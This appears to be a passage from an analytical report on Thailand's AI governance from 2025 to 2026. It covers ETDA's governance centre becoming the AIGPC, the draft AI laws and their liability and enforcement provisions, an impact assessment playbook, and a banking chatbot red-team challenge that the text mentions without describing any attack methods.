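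Much of this resembles the centre's voluntary guidance, but if the software misses a tumour because the vendor neglected risk management, the vendor may have to pay for the harm. The hospital may also be liable if its staff used the software less carefully than professionals should. Failing to meet the standard would not by itself break the law, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. But the authorities could order a company to stop supplying or using prohibited or high-risk AI. If it refused, they could have online platforms remove the service or internet providers block it, and they could seize products containing prohibited AI.

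Some principles covered AI in general. Nobody could reject a contract merely because AI had made it, and people would remain responsible for what their AI did. There was an exception for unexpected actions by AI. For example, a shop whose purchasing software ordered 10,000 boxes of gloves instead of 10 could escape the contract if it could not reasonably have foreseen the error and the seller knew, or could have known, that something was wrong. ETDA was also considering giving people the right to know when AI had made a decision about them, to have it explained and to contest it, perhaps only for high-risk systems.

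To support innovation, the principles would let companies test AI in a sandbox, a controlled trial under an agreement with the supervising agency. A company acting in good faith would avoid penalties for harm during the trial but still owe compensation. It could also reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project served the public interest. Another provision would let developers copy online data for computer analysis, though its owners could refuse commercial use.

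### The centre's proposed part

ETDA proposed that the AIGC, rather than a new regulator, oversee the law's implementation. The AIGC would also advise organisations, support sandboxes, collect figures on readiness and work with partners abroad. It already did most of this. The Thaiger reports that the AIGC would also coordinate enforcement, while sectoral regulators handled the rules for high-risk AI. Two new committees would set policy and monitor risks. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Thailand's draft AI law* lists only research, advice and similar support as the centre's functions, so the extent of its power was unsettled or at least unclear to outsiders.

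Coordinating enforcement would have changed the centre's relationship with the organisations it advised. In 2023, a hospital that found a fault in its AI could ask the clinic for help without worrying about a penalty, but it might hesitate to ask an office that also coordinated action against offenders. Leaving the orders to health regulators would reduce this problem, as long as the centre did not pass on what hospitals told it in confidence.

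### Responses to the draft

About 80 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, gave feedback. The Thaiger reports general support for the balance between preventing harm and promoting innovation. Wisit Wisitsora-at, the digital ministry's permanent secretary, also backed the principles. He said the law should draw Thais into AI rather than set up a barrier, according to The Phuket News' *New AI law wins government support* (2025).

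The most serious objection was that sectoral regulators, on whom the whole design depended, might not be ready to supervise AI. Financial regulators were further along than health regulators, who were still only considering rules in late 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission had published a framework for AI in 2023, and the central bank and the insurance regulator held a hearing on their own guidelines in 2025, as Norton Rose Fulbright notes. The press accounts don't include a response from ETDA to this objection. Respondents also raised AI sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the AI it depends on, and common benchmarks for Thai language models were under consideration.

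Two Thai technology executives asked for more precision. Pochara Arayakarnkul, chief executive of the consultancy Bluebik, warned that much would depend on how the law defined AI. A broad definition could put ordinary software under the new duties, while a narrow one could miss harmful systems. Touchapon Kraisingkorn, who heads AI research at Amity Group, wanted objective criteria for high-risk and prohibited AI, such as the number of users and the damage a system could do. Such criteria would make the law more predictable, although a system with few users can still be dangerous, for example if it controls a ventilator. Touchapon also proposed lighter duties for smaller firms, certified AI auditors, a public portal for incidents, and labelling of AI-generated content that would be voluntary at first.

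Other critics disagreed about how far the law should reach. Tun-atiruj (2025) reported in *Thailand's draft AI rules are 'too broad' and raise privacy concerns* that some experts called the draft too broad and a risk to privacy, but also complained that it had no safeguards for medium-risk AI. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, wanted regulation to focus on high-risk uses and supported a copyright exception for analysing text and data. The Copyright Alliance opposed that exception in *Thailand Draft AI Principles* (2025) and argued that AI developers could buy licences instead.

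ETDA had planned to send the draft to the cabinet by the end of July 2025. In September it was still revising the principles and considering another public hearing.

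## From advisory centre to practice centre, 2025 to 2026

While ETDA was revising its principles for an AI law, it was planning a larger role for the centre. The Thai government announced the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC) in June 2025 at UNESCO's third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok. Paetongtarn Shinawatra, then prime minister, took part in the forum. Thailand's National Security Council promoted the AIGPC as the first regional centre of its kind in Asia.

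The AIGPC would come under the digital ministry, share knowledge about AI ethics, train people in industry and introduce tools to track Thailand's adherence to UNESCO's standards, according to MLex's *Thailand establishes AI Governance Practice Centre to guide ethical AI adoption* (2025). It was part of a national AI programme with a fund of 500 billion baht (about US$15 billion) from public and private investors. The fund is for AI infrastructure across the country and does not indicate the size of the centre's own budget.

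UNESCO's standards come from a recommendation on AI ethics that its member states adopted in 2021. Governments can apply it with two tools. The first is a readiness assessment, which covers a whole country, including its laws, research, education, economy and technical infrastructure. A government might use it to identify which institutions it lacks, and UNESCO published one for Thailand in 2025. The second is an ethical impact assessment, which covers a single AI system and the people it may affect. A hospital might use it to decide whether to buy a system. The centre's main new product in 2026 was a Thai version of the impact assessment.

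### What the practice centre does

Rojana Lamlert, the centre's director, said organisations now needed to know how to carry out AI governance rather than what it was, according to Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026). The AIGPC would help them assess their readiness, analyse risks, design their governance and monitor systems after deployment. It would also help neighbouring countries adapt AI governance to their own laws and infrastructure.

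Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) lists four missions for the AIGPC: developing guidelines and tools, monitoring AI risks and laws, training, and advice. Only monitoring is new as a separate mission. The expert network, which Sak called the clinic's strength in 2022, is no longer a separate mission, although ETDA still counts it among the centre's work. The larger change is in the kind of help offered. In 2023 a hospital could get a guideline and a course from the clinic. The AIGPC also plans pilot projects, tests and a "governance sandbox" for trying out AI under controlled conditions.

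GovInsider reports that ETDA wants an initial group of 40 trainers to reach 3,000 executives by 2027. That is 75 executives per trainer, which seems feasible. But a course for executives will not supply the specialists hospitals need to test medical AI on Thai patients.

The centre has also begun working with schools. After a student used generative AI to alter a classmate's picture and circulated it, ETDA trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics and wrote a playbook for schools. In July 2026 it brought together more than 100 school leaders, teachers, parents and others to help draft a governance framework for education. Its partners were the state bodies for basic education and science teaching, UNICEF Thailand and Silpakorn University, according to the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews.

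### How far the change had gone by December 2026

The conversion took well over a year, and accounts differ on when it happened. In December 2025 the centre briefed more than 35 people from 22 countries who were in Bangkok for a course run by the International Telecommunication Union and Thailand's broadcasting regulator. ETDA was still preparing to set up the AIGPC when it published its account of the visit in February 2026. According to a note at the end, AI tools drafted the article and a named official reviewed, edited and approved it, much as the centre's own guideline on generative AI advises.

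On 22 June 2026 ETDA was restructuring the centre's mission and operations. A week later its chief executive, Chaichana, announced that the AIGC would become the AIGPC. Tanaset (2026) writes in *Governance Meets Reality* that the AIGC "formally became" the practice centre that week, though he also dates the original centre to 2025, three years too late. ETDA was still preparing the upgrade on 24 August, according to the Thai outlet Spring News. By 18 November Post Today was describing the AIGPC as a body ETDA had set up. The new name and programme probably came into use over the summer while the reorganisation continued.

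ETDA wants the AIGPC, a Thai centre with regional ambitions, to gain international recognition as a UNESCO Category 2 centre. A member state funds and runs such a centre in formal association with UNESCO, but the centre is not part of the organisation. The Thai prime minister has discussed the AIGPC with UNESCO's director-general. Feasibility studies, committee reviews and UNESCO's own evaluation should last until early 2028, and the AIGPC will not have Category 2 status before they finish.

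### AI Governance Week 2026

ETDA presented the new centre at its second AI Governance Week, in Bangkok from 29 June to 3 July 2026. More than 1,000 people attended and over 24,000 watched online, according to ETDA's own account, published on 21 July. The programme had 51 sessions and 77 speakers. Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Meta ran workshops on using AI safely, including how to check answers and protect data. These companies sell AI, so they had a commercial interest in teaching people to use it.

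The digital economy minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, argued that governance does not slow innovation, because it creates the trust that leads people to adopt AI. He cited an international index as evidence that Thailand was putting its policies into practice. The index ranked the country second for social acceptance of AI, fifth for inclusive development, 11th for the effectiveness of its governance and 17th for its governance environment. ETDA gives all four figures in its press release of 29 June. The two highest ranks are the least relevant to his argument, since people can be very willing to accept AI whose makers nobody has checked.

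The Thailand AI Readiness Index, also launched that week, could eventually provide better evidence. A state policy office for higher education and research, where Tanaset works, introduced it with two private partners. They aim to assess 5,000 organisations in the index's first year, compared with about 580 that answered ETDA's 2024 survey.

### The impact assessment playbook

The centre's main publication that week was the Thai AI EIA Playbook, a set of 12 toolkits based on UNESCO's ethical impact assessment. ETDA describes the process in six steps. The hypothetical hospital with its X-ray software illustrates what each step might involve.

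1. The hospital sets a goal, such as getting urgent X-rays to a radiologist within an hour.
2. It identifies everyone the software may affect. Besides patients and radiologists, this includes patients whose X-rays the software marks as less urgent, since they may wait longer than before.
3. It assesses the risks. The software may miss more disease in older patients, for instance, or on images from an old machine.
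4. It decides on safeguards before anyone uses the product. A radiologist might have to read every X-ray by the end of the day, whatever the software makes of it.
5. It names the people responsible, including someone who can switch the software off.
6. It monitors the results in real use and compares them with the original goal.

Much of this resembles the 2023 executive guideline. The second step adds the most, because a council of managers, lawyers and IT staff could easily overlook the patients at the back of the queue.

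### The red-teaming exercise

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an opponent might, so that its owner can fix weaknesses before a real attacker exploits them. During AI Governance Week 2026, ETDA held the Thailand Banking AI Red Team Challenge with NECTEC, the banking sector's computer emergency team and the national cyber security agency. Some contestants looked for unsafe, unfair or inaccurate answers from a simulated bank's chatbot. Others tested how well an AI system protected confidential information. Thairath Online's *ETDA Concludes AI Governance Week 2026* (2026) calls the event Thailand's first of its kind.

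ETDA chose banking because banks hold sensitive data and the whole economy depends on them. Banks were also better prepared than most, since financial regulators had moved earlier than others on AI. The contestants attacked a simulation, so their results show little about the safety of any real bank's chatbot, although Tanaset describes the exercise as testing the banking sector. The event was more useful as training, and the organisers plan to use the results to develop benchmarks and testing standards. A similar exercise for hospital AI would need doctors to judge which wrong answers could hurt someone.

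### Compulsory guidance for state agencies

The Bangkok Post reported in late 2024 that all government agencies would have to follow the national guidelines from 2025, but this did not happen on time. On 29 June 2026, Chaichana said the voluntary guideline would become "a mandatory framework for all state agencies using AI" once it was approved, according to GovInsider. ETDA proposed to start enforcing the guidelines in the following months.

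The National Digital Economy and Society Committee, which the digital economy minister chairs, approved the executive guideline the same day, 29 June, according to Tanaset. He does not say whether the cabinet also had to approve it, as ETDA had planned in 2024, before it could bind agencies. It is therefore uncertain whether any agency has to follow the guideline yet.

The difference matters to the hypothetical hospital because the health ministry runs most provincial hospitals in Thailand. The hospital's director could skip the governance council under the voluntary guideline if there was no lawyer to spare, but a compulsory guideline would require a council, or at least a good reason for not having one. Somebody would also have to check compliance. If agencies only had to report that a council existed, many could comply by adding a line to an existing committee's duties, without making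 the X-ray software any safer.

### The draft act of July 2026

ETDA opened a full draft AI act for public comment in July 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives the date as 2 July, while Rajah & Tann's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026) gives 9 July, with comments due by 14 August. Tanaset also gives 9 July.

ETDA again modelled the draft partly on the EU's AI Act. The draft would ban AI that manipulates people subliminally or causes widespread unfair discrimination by processing irrelevant data, and a new national committee could add other bans. A royal decree would designate high-risk systems in fields such as health, energy and transport. The 2025 principles had left sectoral regulators to decide which systems were prohibited or high-risk. Rajah & Tann notes that operators of medium-risk systems would also have duties. This answers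 one complaint about the 2025 version.

The new draft's liability rules are also stricter. Under the 2025 principles, a vendor might have had to pay for a missed tumour if it had neglected risk management. The draft would make those responsible jointly liable even if no one was careless. Their only defences would be force majeure, the victim's own conduct or an official order. This would help patients, who can rarely find out how a vendor trained its software. It could also discourage a small hospital from using AI that would catch more tumours than it missed.

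Public bodies would have further duties. Tanaset reports that the draft provides for ethical impact assessments and a public registry of government AI systems, so public bodies could use the centre's new playbook to meet a legal requirement. The national committee could also prescribe terms for companies' contracts to supply AI to government or critical infrastructure, covering security, product changes and what happens when the contract ends. A hospital buying AI has little power to negotiate such terms alone.

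### ETDA's powers under the draft

Accounts of ETDA's powers differ. Tanaset writes that ETDA could order corrective action, suspend a service or block a system outright. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the regulator could order a company to correct inadequate measures, but it would need the minister's approval and then a court order to suspend a service or recall a product. It would also have to go to court to have internet providers block a system. Administrative fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht (roughly US$30,000 to US$150,000), a far heavier burden for a Thai start-up than for Google.

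Rajah & Tann goes further and finds that the draft does not clearly designate a single regulator. The firm expects sectoral regulators to write much of the detail. The centre's role is also unclear. Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the 2025 proposal named the existing AI Governance Center (AIGC) to oversee the law, but none of the three accounts of the new draft describes a role for the centre.

### Where the bill stands

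After the consultation, ETDA had to review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the text. The ministry would then ask the cabinet to approve it in principle before it went through the ordinary legislative process. Rajah & Tann estimates that the law will be enacted and take effect in six to 24 months. The longer estimate would end in the summer of 2028, close to the earliest date that fits the estimate Sak made in 2024. Meanwhile, Vietnam has become the first country in Southeast Asia to pass a dedicated AI law.

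The cabinet had probably not approved the bill by 20 October 2026. On that day it reviewed the status of 39 bills it had already approved, according to Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026). Five were with the Council of State, the government's legal office, and two were with a committee that coordinates business with the House of Representatives. The article names all seven, and none concerns AI. It names only some of the other 32, which were already in parliament, but the AI bill could be among them only if it had passed every earlier stage in the nine weeks after the consultation closed. In November Post Today reported that ETDA was still pushing for what would be Thailand's first AI law.

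### Advice and enforcement in one agency

ETDA sees no conflict between helping organisations and regulating them. According to Spring News, it calls itself a "Co-Creation Regulator & Facilitator", and it already does both with online platforms. It oversees them under a law on digital platform services and handles public complaints, but it also uses persuasion. In March 2026, for example, it encouraged platforms to publish merchants' fees in one schedule and give 15 days' notice of changes.

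There is a practical case for the same arrangement in AI. Rajah & Tann notes that the draft gives little guidance on which safeguards are adequate. If the centre advises a hospital to keep its software's logs for six months, the hospital will want to know that the enforcer agrees. Thailand also has few people who understand both medical AI and the law, and two agencies would compete for them.

AI differs from platforms in how ETDA would learn of a problem. A merchant who thinks a platform's fee is unfair has good reason to complain to ETDA. When medical software starts missing tumours, the hospital and the vendor may be the only ones who know, and under strict liability both would have much to lose by telling a regulator. If Tilleke & Gibbins' reading is right, the need for a court order would give the hospital and vendor some protection.

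ETDA could reasonably both answer general questions and enforce the law. Receiving confidential reports of faults is harder to combine with enforcement, so the hospital would be better off taking those to an adviser outside the agency, perhaps at a university.

### Who speaks for the centre in 2026

Rojana, who had led the AIGC team when it wrote the generative AI guideline, spoke for the centre as its director in June 2026. Chaichana announced the conversion and described the plans for compulsory guidance. On the opening day of AI Governance Week, Gasser, who still chaired the international panel, spoke about guardrails for safe innovation.

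In March 2026 ETDA still listed Sak as its senior advisor, and his name came first among the centre's expert fellows. A brief search of Thai websites and news found no statement by him from 2026, but it was too limited to rule one out.
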